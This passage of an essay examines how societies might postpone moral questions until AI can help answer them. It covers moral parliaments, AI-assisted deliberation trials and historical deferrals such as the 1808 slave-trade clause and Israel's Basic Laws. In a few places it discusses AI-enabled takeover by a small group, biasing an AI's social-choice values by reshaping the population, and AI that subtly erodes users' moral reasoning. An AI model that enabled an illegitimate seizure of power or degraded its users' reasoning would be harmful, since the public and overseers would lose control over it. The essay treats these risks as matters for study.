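Bostrom and Ord developed the moral parliament for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, recommend letting the delegates bargain before a vote in which each plan's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer concessions, since it might lose.

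In the galaxies example, this gives the three groups 50, 30 and 20 delegates. If they reach no bargain, the draw gives the cautious group an expected rating of 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 64, the total group 44 and the threshold group 40. All three would do better by agreeing on the spacious plan, which they rate at 70, 70 and 100. If the cautious group rated that plan at only 60, it would expect 62 from the draw and would hold out for a plan that left more than five of the galaxies empty.

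A real random draw might select a plan that almost everyone hates. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord suppose that the delegates expect a draw when they bargain, but the plan with the most votes then wins. Someone thinking alone can assume that the imaginary delegates don't know the real rule. Real voters would find out, and the cautious half would have much less reason to bargain, since the others could at best tie with it. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish combining moral considerations from combining the views of a society. The imaginary parliament works less well when people move it from the first task to the second.

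#### Dividing the galaxies and trading

People could also divide the galaxies in proportion to how many of them favor each use, with 50 left empty, 30 crowded and 20 spacious. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a similar approach, in which a donor splits money between charities according to how confident the donor is in the theories that recommend each one. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in something like this way.

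If twice as many galaxies are twice as good or bad, the groups would rate this division at 64, 44 and 40, the same as the average result of the draw, but with the division, no group would risk losing everything. Division works best when groups don't mind what their neighbours do. Here the cautious group would mind a great deal, because it thinks the 30 crowded galaxies would contain many miserable people.

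The groups could then trade, as Moorhouse and MacAskill hope people with different moral views will. All three could agree to make every galaxy spacious, because they all prefer that to the division.

But trade starts from what people already have, and that starting distribution may be unfair. If the total group had begun with 90 galaxies and the others with five each, it would have rated the division at 93.5 and refused the spacious plan. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* contrasts compromise with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. For example, two well-informed states that negotiate to avoid a war would settle roughly according to each one's chance of winning it.

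| Procedure | Result | Cautious | Total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes wins | All empty | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Honest ratings | All spacious | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Draw without bargaining | One plan, by chance | 64 on average | 44 on average | 40 on average |
| Moral parliament | Probably all spacious | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Division | 50 empty, 30 crowded, 20 spacious | 64 | 44 | 40 |
| Division, then trade | Possibly all spacious | 70 | 70 | 100 |

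The spacious plan does well because every group rates it fairly highly. If each group considered the others' favourite plans worthless, they would have nothing to agree on, and the choice between a vote and a division would matter much more.

All of these results also depend on whose votes are counted. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could bias an AI that follows society's values by changing the society, in extreme cases through fertility policy or genocide. If, for every 100 existing voters, the total group created 21 digital voters who shared its view, the crowded plan would beat the empty one by 51 votes to 50.

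### Trials of AI-supported deliberation

AI could make wide participation more practical by reading and summarising what thousands of people write. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this with the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and published the results in *Science* in 2024. In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements for the group, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

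That is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean the AI and the mediators did equally well. A statement can also win support by avoiding the point people disagree on. In the galaxy example, all three groups could endorse "future people should have good lives" without agreeing on whether to create any.

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran a trial called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept rules that had broad support across groups with different opinions, and trained a model on them. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and was about as capable. Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights from this research to the rules for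 its Claude 3 models.

Keeping only widely supported rules makes sense for a chatbot, but it would remove most of the questions that supporters of deferral want to postpone. Another 2023 trial, funded by OpenAI, had the same limitation. Among 500 people chosen to represent the US population, Republicans and Democrats agreed on the values a chatbot should use when someone asks for advice about abortion, which is much easier than agreeing about abortion itself.

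More recent trials have been larger or closer to real decisions. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas for the area's next 25 years. Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to organise the results, which went to local leaders as advice. In August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its rules for its models. It changed some of the rules and rejected other suggested changes. In 2026, *DeliberationBench* measured how AI changed people's opinions, but the participants had no decision to make.

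No one with power had to follow the result of any of these trials. Anthropic and OpenAI each chose which suggestions to accept, so the public influenced their decisions without controlling them. A company could promise to adopt any rule that won enough support and passed a safety test, but then it would matter a great deal who ran the test.

### When a few people decide for everyone

A small group with obedient AI could ignore all of these procedures, because it would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders. A takeover might not require force. For example, a company's leaders could use AI to design and launch spacecraft, and settle distant galaxies before the public had finished discussing whether anyone should.

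Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Such refusals would restore part of the old check, but they would also make Claude less obedient and require it to judge which uses of power are legitimate.

Much depends on who gains control. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, worries most about ideological fanatics and people with malevolent traits, such as sadism and narcissism. But ordinary people could also do badly if there were too few of them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a hypothetical million people who each own a galaxy and value copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as something everyone values a little, such as a flourishing civilisation.

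If each person acts alone, they fill their galaxy with copies, which is worth 1,000 to them. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies worth 1 each to them, a total of 1,000,000, which makes everyone 1,000 times better off by their own standards.

Suppose that ten people with the same values own all million galaxies. Each can fill 100,000 galaxies with copies, which is worth 100 million, while an agreement would still be worth only 1 million, so they will choose the copies. In this model, an agreement is better for each person only if more than 1,000 people share the galaxies equally. Concentrating power therefore changes the outcome even when the rulers are no more selfish than anyone else.

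The agreement is hard to enforce, because each owner would prefer to keep making copies while the others contribute. Forethought favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for shared goals. The model assumes that doubling the resources for a purpose doubles its value. But some people may spend a fixed share of their resources on each purpose whatever the price, and the agreement wouldn't lead them to spend more on shared goals. People might also share a taste for something worthless or cruel.

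### Harsh majorities

In 2021, Wei Dai gave a reason to fear wide participation too. He thought many alignment researchers imagine that people suspect they are confused about morality and want to reason their way to better values. In his view, this describes only moral philosophers and a few others. He thought Will Storr's book *The Status Game* gave a more typical picture. It describes morality largely as a way for people to win the approval of their group. If such people asked an obedient AI to make them more moral, they might partly want it to remove their doubts about what they already believe.

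Dai said that part of him was more scared of many futures with aligned AI than of one in which a misaligned AI wiped out biological life. People might use their power to punish simulated enemies, for instance. Dai has since added that the role of status in moral views is hard to discuss, because people lose status by admitting that they hold a view to gain it.

A majority can also do harm by banning things. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* observes that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, though someone who values only pleasure might count them among the best things money can buy.

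One commenter objected that philosophers seek status too, in a group that rewards different behaviour. If so, handing the decision to experts wouldn't avoid the problem. The commenter proposed that AI give each person a private world, as isolated from the others as that person wanted. To protect people from their neighbours, the commenter suggested two rounds of bargaining. In the first, the AI would ignore everyone's wishes about how other people live, and the result would set a minimum for each person. In the second, people would bargain over all their wishes, but nobody would have to accept less than that minimum.

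Suppose most people want gay sex to stop everywhere. In an ordinary vote, they could ban it. Under the two-round scheme, to get a gay couple to stop, they would have to offer something the couple valued more, and the couple could refuse.

Dai doubted that private worlds would be good enough. He guessed that their value might lie midway on a logarithmic scale between a universe of paperclips and the best possible future. If the universe of paperclips is worth 1 and the best future 10^30, the midpoint is 10^15, a quadrillionth of the best. The shortfall would matter little to someone who mainly wants a safe and pleasant life, but it would be an enormous loss to someone who wants to do as much good as possible.

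The minimum also protects only those who take part in the bargaining, and the commenter would include only people alive when the AI is launched. A man could fill his private world with new people designed to have low status so that he could lord it over them, and they would have had no say in either round of bargaining. The commenter agreed that this could be bad but still preferred it to extinction, and expected future people to be safe if enough of those alive now cared about them.

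## How a postponed question can stay unanswered

None of these ways of combining people's views helps if nobody starts deliberating. People can lose the benefit of postponing a question even if nobody takes an irreversible step. They may never begin to reflect on it, never finish, or never act on their conclusions.

Suppose a parliament lets companies use digital workers under temporary rules, and promises to decide what people owe these workers once researchers know more. Thirty years later the temporary rules still apply. There are four likely reasons:

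- Parliament never gave anyone the job of finding out.
- Countries that stopped to think lost business to countries that didn't.
- Companies that profited from the temporary rules fought every attempt to replace them.
- Researchers wrote many reports, but nobody could tell whether they had answered the question.

Any one of these four obstacles could leave the question unanswered. In the model of waiting, *r* was the chance that people reflect. If they have an 80% chance of overcoming each obstacle, and the obstacles are independent, *r* is 0.8^4, or about 0.41. With the model's other numbers at their starting values, a ten-year wait is worthwhile if *r* is above 0.33, so waiting is better in this case. If the chance is 75% for each obstacle, *r* falls to about 0.32 and deciding now is slightly better.

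### Nobody has the job of asking

Obedient AI won't necessarily raise a question that people have neglected. If a trade minister asks it to help increase exports, it will do that. But if she never asks what people owe digital workers, an AI that leaves value questions to her may not raise that question.

Researchers also have reasons to work on something else. In an online discussion in October 2025, one philosopher said he spent about half his research time on essays about recent AI progress and half on philosophical work about the long-term future. He suspected the philosophical work was more important, but the essays were in greater demand and it was easier to show progress on them.

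Some readers of MacAskill's essay on viatopia doubted that people would ever hold the discussion he hopes for. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter objected to his use of "we", writing that if "we" were able to have a productive discussion about where to go, "we" would already have had it.

### Problems that leaders can't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow an AI's release until someone solves it. Dai thinks leaders may allow a release while illegible problems remain unsolved, because these problems are obscure or fall in a common blind spot. An AI that deletes customers' files has a legible problem, while one that slowly makes its users worse at moral reasoning probably has an illegible one.

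Dai concludes that solving legible problems can do harm, because it leads a company to release its AI sooner. Suppose separate teams need six years to solve the legible problems and ten to solve the illegible ones. If the company releases its AI once the legible problems are solved, four years of work on the illegible problems remain. Extra researchers who solved the legible problems in three years would bring the release forward and leave seven years of that work undone.

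One commenter was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable AI does harm only if someone releases it too early or fails to secure it. He also acknowledged Christiano's counterargument that researchers may need to solve some legible problems to gain the skills for solving less legible ones.

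Other commenters doubted that leaders would stop even for problems they could see. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's model Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release AI regardless, solving legible problems is simply useful, because it doesn't bring the release forward. But leaders who ignore obvious dangers are also unlikely to wait for moral philosophy, which makes deferral less likely to work.

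In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai lists the problems he has spent years trying to explain, including the danger that power will corrupt people's values. He feels somewhat hopeless about getting the relevant people to understand them all. Future AI advisers might understand them, but only if the advisers are good at philosophy. He thinks it may be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see. This message is simpler, but it doesn't help leaders decide when a release has become safe enough.

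### Philosophers inside AI companies

In October 2025, Dai complained that alignment teams had almost no professional philosophers to oversee them. Askell was the only philosopher he knew of who worked in alignment or closely with alignment researchers. Six years earlier, he had published a list of problems that philosophers could help with, and he wasn't aware of any concrete follow-up. He wondered whether companies were wary of philosophers because professional ethicists had done badly in medicine, citing bans on trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with COVID.

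The shortage is less severe now. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists nine philosophers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Askell, Carlsmith and Gabriel. A July update adds Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on alignment and the character of its models. The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying in June that the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules.

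Philosophers who oversaw an AI company could insist that it investigate whether its model suffers before releasing it, while philosophers on its staff may only be able to recommend this. Some of the work philosophers do for AI companies is also much narrower than the postponed questions. Samuel Elgin, who consults for AI companies, explained below the Daily Nous list that he gives a model a dilemma, challenges the weak points in its argument and reports on how well it reasoned.

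The Week also describes fears of "ethics-washing", in which companies hire philosophers partly to look responsible, and notes that these philosophers ultimately answer to investors. H. Mustafa Akyol, whose essay was introduced in October in *Your Sunday Read* (The Philosopher, 2026), worries that institutions turn critical thinkers into people who apply established frameworks without questioning them. Hiring philosophers can also add to the problem Dai describes. Dai traced his idea about legible problems to feeling bad, without knowing why, when he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. He had long wanted more philosophers in AI safety, but he realised that he wanted them to work on problems nobody else could see.

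Some philosophers do work on postponed questions. Robert Long, for example, runs Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems have wellbeing and deserve moral concern. But no government or company has to wait for the answer.

### Reflecting while rivals compete

A government that waits for the answer may fall behind one that doesn't. Christiano's proposal in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* is meant to remove this disadvantage. He uses "deliberation" for activities such as working out what we want, learning from one another and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He fears that competition will distort deliberation. People under pressure would adopt the ideas that spread best and hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, even if they would rather wait for one they trust.

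If two rival countries agreed to pause while they thought about value questions, they would have to halt economic growth as well as their armies, since any growth might give one of them an advantage later. If they competed first and reflected afterwards, years of rivalry would change the people who did the reflecting.

Christiano would instead let the competition continue and protect deliberation from its effects. As in his strategy-stealing argument, each country's obedient AI would gather influence and keep citizens safe while they worked out how to use that influence. This works only if each AI remains obedient, keeps up with its rivals and shields people well enough that the competition doesn't affect their conclusions.

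The proposal is weakest on persuasion, where deliberation and competition overlap. The two countries need to talk, because each has experience and arguments the other lacks. But each can also use the conversation to mislead the other, and they may race to become smarter so they can do this more effectively. They could think separately for a long time, but one might turn hostile, and the other might not be able to tell. Christiano suggests that they agree early on not to manipulate each other, and that they perhaps share detailed records of what each did while they were apart, but he expects the result to be messy.

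Slow talks can also leave one side far ahead before the two sides agree on anything. Christiano suggests, as a stopgap, that both sides agree not to look at who is winning until they reach a fuller agreement. That would be hard to arrange between countries, because their leaders could hardly avoid knowing the size of their own armies.

Protection from competition may also remove a reason to reflect at all. Christiano gives the example of someone who never wants to think seriously about what to do with her resources. Normally she would gradually lose them to people who cared more about the future, but under his proposal she could keep them forever. He thinks competition does some good by weeding out careless people and communities with bad habits of thought, and he finds it scary to give that up. One remedy would be to keep safer kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good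 places to live.

In the discussion below the essay, Dai took this worry further, suggesting that few people may be able to deliberate well without competitive pressure. He argued that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because countries conquered others or adopted the standards to avoid conquest. Without that pressure, standards might drift at random, like fashions in clothing, as people adopt beliefs to signal things about themselves. Christiano saw little evidence that such decline would be permanent. Dai replied that nobody can see far enough ahead to have direct evidence of that, but that he could already see severe decline.

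Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed about 20%, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. He thought competitive pressure might prevent about half of those avoidable mistakes, saving about 5% of the total value. Even on his lower estimate, he considered the problem about as important as AI alignment, and he guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

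Christiano had imagined people deliberating for ten years, or as long as a generation, but he conceded that this might be unrealistic. His best guess was that people would quickly make agreements to protect slower thinkers from heavy losses. Slower thinkers therefore depend on the goodwill of faster ones, or on reaching such agreements before anyone has a decisive lead.

### People who gain from the temporary rules

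Even a government with no foreign rivals may face opposition at home. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that parliament will give digital workers rights that cost the company $1 billion a year. Each year of delay is worth $300 million to the company, far more than the $100 million a year it might spend on lobbying. The digital workers have no money to lobby for their rights. The company's stake also grows with the industry, so the question becomes harder to reopen each year.

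Even opponents may agree to leave a question closed. Say companies and trade unions each expect an even chance of winning if parliament rewrites the rules, and each would mind a loss twice as much as it would welcome a win. Reopening the question is then worth

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5

to both of them. Each side may think the present rules are wrong and still prefer them to the risk of something worse.

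### No test for a finished answer

If parliament does appoint a panel on digital workers, the panel will need a way to tell when its work is done. No computer can check its conclusion the way it can check a mathematical proof. The panel could stop once two-thirds of its members vote for the same answer, but they might agree only because they have grown used to each other's views.

The panel could instead stop once five years have passed without an argument that changes its majority view. Suppose critics submit ten new objections a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing that view. The panel then has about a 95% chance of finishing after the first five years. If AI helps critics submit 1,000 objections a year, the chance of no change in any given five-year period falls to about 0.7%. Objections would probably become less effective as the panel dealt with the strongest ones, but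 AI could still prevent the panel from finishing for a very long time. A panel that wanted to finish could make the opposite mistake and stop looking for objections.

But people can act without being certain. Judges decide where a child will live even though philosophers still disagree about what makes a good childhood, and judges can change the arrangement later. Similarly, Parliament could act on the panel's best current answer and keep the question under review.

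### Questions that can stay open

Perhaps people should never give a final answer. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested a viatopia "all the way down", in which people would treat every answer about how society should live as provisional, even eons from now. The reader feared that a society might otherwise commit to a vision that seemed excellent but was narrow, because its members couldn't imagine what it left out.

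Pluralist societies already leave some questions unanswered. People who disagree about whether God exists can share roads and courts, marry each other and change their minds. Calling that a failure to finish deliberating would be strange, and an official answer would probably make many of them worse off. This works because people can live by different answers without imposing them on others, but for other questions, current practice already amounts to an answer.

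| Question | What happens if nobody answers it | Can it stay open? |
|---|---|---|
| Which religion, if any, is true? | People live by different answers | Yes, indefinitely |
| What makes a person's own life go well? | People try different ways of living | Yes, if they can change course |
| How should people use distant galaxies? | The galaxies stay empty | Yes, while everyone holds back |
| Does an extra happy life make the world better? | Philosophers go on disagreeing | Only until someone has to decide how many people to create |
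| How much does a hen's suffering matter? | Farmers go on crowding hens | No |
| Do digital workers have interests? | Companies go on using them as tools | No |

Leaving the galaxies empty for now loses little if everyone holds back, since Christiano guessed that each year of delay forfeits only about a billionth of the future's value. But any harm from delaying questions about hens and digital workers would fall on them. Their present treatment might turn out to be right, but people would be continuing it out of habit, without having examined the question.

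Keeping questions open forever also has drawbacks. If people always hold half their resources in reserve in case they think of a better use, they never benefit from that half. To keep every question open, they would also have to stop anyone who wanted to settle one for good, and that ban would itself be a final answer about how society should live. Permanent openness is easier to defend if people act on provisional answers and refuse only to make them permanent.

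### Forcing an answer or a review

The EA Forum and newsletters can keep people discussing a question, but only an institution can make those in power respond to it. Michigan, for example, automatically asks its voters every 16 years whether to call a convention to rewrite the state constitution. According to WCMU's *Michigan voters to decide if its time for a constitutional convention* (2026), the reasoning was that serious faults in the structure of government take a few years to show, and that after 16 years people should decide whether it is working.

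On November 3, 2026, Michigan voters were asked whether to hold a constitutional convention. A coalition of labour, business and advocacy groups spent nearly $3 million opposing it (House, *Michigan elections*, 2026). They argued that a convention would waste money and might overturn provisions that voters had already approved, such as a 2022 amendment protecting access to abortion. Voters rejected the convention (WKAR, *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions*, 2026). The question will return in 2042 (Citizens Research Council of Michigan, *A Brief Michigan Constitutional History*).

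Under Michigan's rule, nobody can keep the question off the ballot. But the rule only requires voters to decide whether to hold a review, and if they vote no, the existing constitution continues. Their rejection of a review doesn't show that the rule failed, since they may have been satisfied with the constitution.

A deadline puts more pressure on those who benefit from delay if they would dislike what happens when it passes. Parliament could require companies to stop using digital workers in ten years unless it has passed permanent rules by then. The companies would then want a decision as much as anyone. But they would also press for a hasty one in their favour, and stopping the digital workers might harm those workers if they have interests. Parliament would be deliberately setting the kind of deadline Bostrom had in mind in 2014, when he described the task of working out human values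 before AI becomes powerful as "philosophy with a deadline". Semafor's *AI revolution boosts work for philosophers* recalls the phrase.

Parliament could also make a particular body responsible for the question. Philosophers who want governments to protect future generations have proposed research institutions, assessments of how policies will affect them, citizens' assemblies and even separate legislative chambers. A body for digital minds would need the power to force a vote in parliament, or ministers could ignore its reports. Its members might also prefer never to finish, since that would end their jobs, so parliament could give them a fixed term and require them to publish their best answer, including any disagreements, when it ends.

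The body would need AI labour too. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem took about 880,000 agent-hours. A rule reserving 1% of that for moral questions would give the body 8,800 agent-hours, about as many hours as one person works in five years. Agents could use them to look for neglected objections, gather evidence about consciousness and work out what each answer would imply in practice. Someone independent of the companies should choose the questions, since the companies have a stake in the answers.

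Requiring every company to reserve some computing power also reduces the competitive penalty for stopping to think. If one company has 100 units of computing power and its rival has 80, a 1% reserve leaves them with 99 and 79.2, so the larger company still has 1.25 times as much. A company that set aside 1% by itself would fall slightly behind. The rule would have to cover foreign companies too, or domestic companies would fall slightly behind them.

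## Constitutions, treaties and research limits that postponed disputes over values

Parliaments, diplomats and scientists postponed disputes over values long before anyone proposed doing so with AI. Six cases are old enough to judge. Three come from constitutions: the US clause barring Congress from ending the slave trade before 1808, Israel's decision to write its constitution in stages, and India's instruction to adopt a single family law. The others are a rule that kept slavery petitions out of debate in the US House of Representatives, the freeze on claims to Antarctica, and the 14-day limit on growing human embryos. The important facts in each case are what people postponed, what rule applied in the meantime, who gained from that rule, what was supposed to prompt a decision, and what happened.

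### Why people agree not to decide

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), describes how people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Two legislators may both vote to ban cages for hens, one because hens suffer and the other because crowding spreads disease. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) discusses the reverse case, in which people accept abstract words such as "equality under the law" but disagree about what they require. Sunstein thinks constitutions depend on agreements of this kind.

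People can also stop talking about a subject. In *Gag Rules or The Politics of Omission* (1988), the political theorist Stephen Holmes gave the example of old friends in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who avoid the subject of Israel to stay friends. Avoiding one bitter dispute also leaves a group more attention for other subjects.

Ginsburg and Dixon (2011) argue in *Deciding not to decide* that leaving a matter to later legislators can help the drafters of a constitution in two ways. First, it can make agreement easier to reach. Kenya's new constitution almost failed in 2010 because of an argument over an abortion clause. Second, it can reduce the mistakes drafters make because they can't foresee how conditions will change. Of 981 national constitutions, 59% left at least one of 120 listed matters to ordinary law. Each additional matter left to ordinary law was associated with a roughly 5% lower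 risk that the country would replace its constitution, after adjustments for democracy, ethnic divisions and other differences. Postponing may not have caused constitutions to last, since people who trust one another may find it easier both to postpone disputes and to keep a constitution.

In *Constitution-writing in deeply divided societies* (2010), Hanna Lerner studied countries whose citizens disagreed about what the state was for. Her most successful example is Ireland. Its 1922 constitution derived all authority from the Irish people but also made the British king head of state. Each side got the words it had insisted on, and within about 15 years the Irish had removed the references to the king. But Lerner also found that temporary arrangements can be harder to change than a constitution, because informal understandings lack the amendment procedure that constitutions usually have.

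### The slave trade until 1808

At the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution, delegates from South Carolina and Georgia refused to join a union that could stop them importing enslaved Africans. The convention agreed that Congress could not ban the trade before 1808, and that nobody could amend this clause before then. An earlier draft had set the date at 1800, and James Madison objected to the later date, warning that twenty years would produce "all the mischief that can be apprehended" from the trade.

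In return, according to Ginsburg and Dixon, southern delegates let Congress regulate commerce by a simple majority instead of two-thirds. Some historians think these delegates expected the population to grow fastest in the southwest, which would have given the South control of Congress by 1808, but the population grew faster in the northwest.

Planters who wanted more enslaved workers gained most from the interim rule. South Carolina, which had closed its ports to the trade, reopened them in 1803, and traders brought in about 40,000 people before the deadline. Congress didn't have to act when the deadline came, but it banned the trade as soon as it could. In 1807 the House voted 113 to 5 for a ban, which took effect on January 1, 1808. By then every state except South Carolina had forbidden importing enslaved people. Many Virginia planters also favoured a ban, because they had more enslaved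 workers than they needed and could sell them for more if no others arrived by sea.

The delegates set a date after which Congress could ban the import of enslaved people, but they set no date for ending slavery. Many of them expected slavery to fade away. Instead, the number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Enslaved people had no vote, yet three-fifths of them counted toward their state's seats in the House. Slaveholders therefore gained power as the enslaved population grew, and slavery ended only after a civil war.

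### Silence in the House

In the 1830s abolitionists began sending Congress large numbers of petitions, many asking it to end slavery in Washington, DC. In May 1836 the House voted to set aside every petition about slavery without printing or discussing it. Members renewed this "gag rule" each session, and in 1840 they made it a standing rule that the House would not even receive such petitions.

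The rule suited slaveholders, and also party leaders who needed votes in both North and South. Nothing in it would have led to a decision on slavery. Abolitionists responded with more petitions, over 100,000 in the 1837–38 session. John Quincy Adams, a former president who now sat in the House, attacked the rule year after year. Many northerners who cared little about slavery resented losing their right to petition, and in December 1844 the House repealed the rule by 108 to 80.

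Holmes's friends in Cambridge both chose to avoid the subject, but the U.S. House's gag rule imposed silence on antislavery petitioners. The enslaved people they spoke for had no seat in the House. The rule postponed debate for eight years and gave the abolitionists a second cause, the right to petition.

### Israel's constitution in stages

When Israel declared independence in May 1948, its founders promised a constitution by October 1. They missed the date mainly because secular and religious Jews disagreed about the place of Jewish religious law, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Government and Politics*. David Ben-Gurion, the first prime minister, also wanted to wait because most of the people he hoped would become Israelis had not arrived yet. He asked what right the state had to bind "millions of men, women and children yet to settle within its borders" (Stein 2025). Supporters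 of postponing value questions until AI can help make a similar argument about future generations.

In June 1950 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, asked a committee to prepare the constitution one chapter at a time, with each chapter a separate "Basic Law" and no deadline. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Knesset votes compromise on adoption of constitution* reported that the religious parties had wanted to postpone the work indefinitely, while 37 members had wanted a constitution at once. Fifty members voted for the compromise. The agency reported no votes against it, though Lerner counts 38.

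Meanwhile, Israelis followed a loose set of understandings called the religious status quo. Public institutions kept the Sabbath and served kosher food, and religious courts had sole control of marriage and divorce. This arrangement benefited the Orthodox parties most. Under Jewish law a husband can refuse his wife a divorce, and Lerner writes that thousands of women could not remarry as a result. Hundreds of thousands of Israelis could not legally marry in the country, including immigrants whom the rabbis didn't recognise as Jews and who belonged to no other religion. Non-Jewish citizens, about a fifth of the population, took no part in the early constitutional debates.

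In 1948 Ben-Gurion let about 400 religious students postpone military service as a temporary concession. The concession grew, and by 2026 an estimated 80,000 eligible ultra-Orthodox men had not enlisted, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Major constitutional shift as Israel passes law making Torah study a ‘foundation’* (2026).

The missing chapters also left courts and politicians fighting over who had final authority. Since the 1990s the Supreme Court has struck down ordinary laws that conflict with a Basic Law, according to The iCenter, an educational organisation. In 2023 Benjamin Netanyahu's government tried to weaken the courts, leading to months of mass protests. Bandel (2026) reports in *Israel’s constitutional crisis deepens as 10 explosive petitions await High Court rulings* that by July 2026 the government had said it would not honour a ruling about a broadcasting regulator.

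That month the Knesset passed a one-sentence Basic Law by 63 votes to 52, making Torah study a "foundational value" of the state. Opposition members said it was meant to protect the exemptions from military service. Netanyahu's coalition then lost its majority in the October election. On December 1 the new Knesset gave first approval to three bills that would undo much of his judicial programme, according to Xinhua's *Israeli lawmakers move to roll back Netanyahu's judicial overhaul* (2026). Each bill needs two more votes.

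Israelis are now debating whether to postpone again. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel needs a 'Thin Constitution' to end the battle over judicial reform*, the legal scholar Yedidia Stern proposes a constitution that covers only the structure of government and rests on broad consensus. He worries that each new majority will otherwise erase the laws of the last. Two law professors, Roznai and Hostovsky Brandes (2026), had already criticised the general idea in August in *Israel's 'thin constitution' argument just collapsed*. They argued that leaving values out is itself a value judgment, because it preserves whatever values earlier majorities wrote in. Israel would keep a Basic Law on Torah study and still have none that explicitly guarantees equality. Their objection is strongest if the new constitution makes existing Basic Laws harder to amend, because a thin constitution would settle much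 less if later majorities could still revise those laws easily.

### India's single family law

When India's Constituent Assembly wrote the constitution between 1946 and 1949, Hindus, Muslims and others had their own rules on marriage, divorce and inheritance. Some members wanted one secular code for everyone. Many Muslims who had stayed in India after the violence of partition feared that such a code would erase their identity. Under Article 44, the state must "endeavour to secure" a uniform civil code, but the assembly set no date for this and placed the article among principles that no court can enforce.

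In the meantime each community kept its own family law. In 1955 and 1956 parliament reformed Hindu law, giving Hindu women the right to divorce and banning polygamy, but it left Muslim law largely alone. Muslim religious authorities kept their influence, and governments avoided a fight with Muslim voters. Much of the harm fell on Muslim women, who had held only one of the roughly 300 seats in the constituent assembly.

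In 1985 India's Supreme Court ruled that Shah Bano, an elderly Muslim woman whose husband had divorced her, was entitled to maintenance under the general criminal code. The judges also called for a uniform civil code. Muslim leaders saw this as an attempt to impose Hindu ways on them, and in 1986 the government passed a law that excluded divorced Muslim women from the criminal code's maintenance provisions. Lerner concludes that the state had moved further from the uniform civil code that Article 44 aims for. The dispute over maintenance had become a test of whether Muslims belonged in India, which made it harder to discuss on its merits.

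Judges later restored much of what parliament had taken away, and in 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that divorced Muslim women could again use the general law. In January 2025 Uttarakhand became the first state since independence to put its own uniform code into force. The code bans polygamy and gives daughters equal inheritance, but it exempts tribal communities and requires unmarried couples who live together to register. Critics say it reflects the Hindu majority's idea of uniformity. As of January 2025, 75 years after the constitution took effect, India still had no national code.

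The assembly took a different approach to choosing a national language, making Hindi the official language but keeping English in use for a 15-year transition. As the end of the transition approached in the 1960s, people in states where few spoke Hindi rioted, and parliament let English continue. It is still in official use.

### Claims to Antarctica

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlap. In 1952 Argentine forces fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing, recognised nobody else's claims and reserved the right to make their own.

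In 1959 these nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty. Under Article IV, no country gives up its claim or has to recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does can strengthen or weaken a claim. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Antarctic base in 1977, and her son was born there, but under the treaty the birth gave the Argentine claim no support. Countries therefore lose much of the usual reason to hurry, because getting there first brings no legal advantage.

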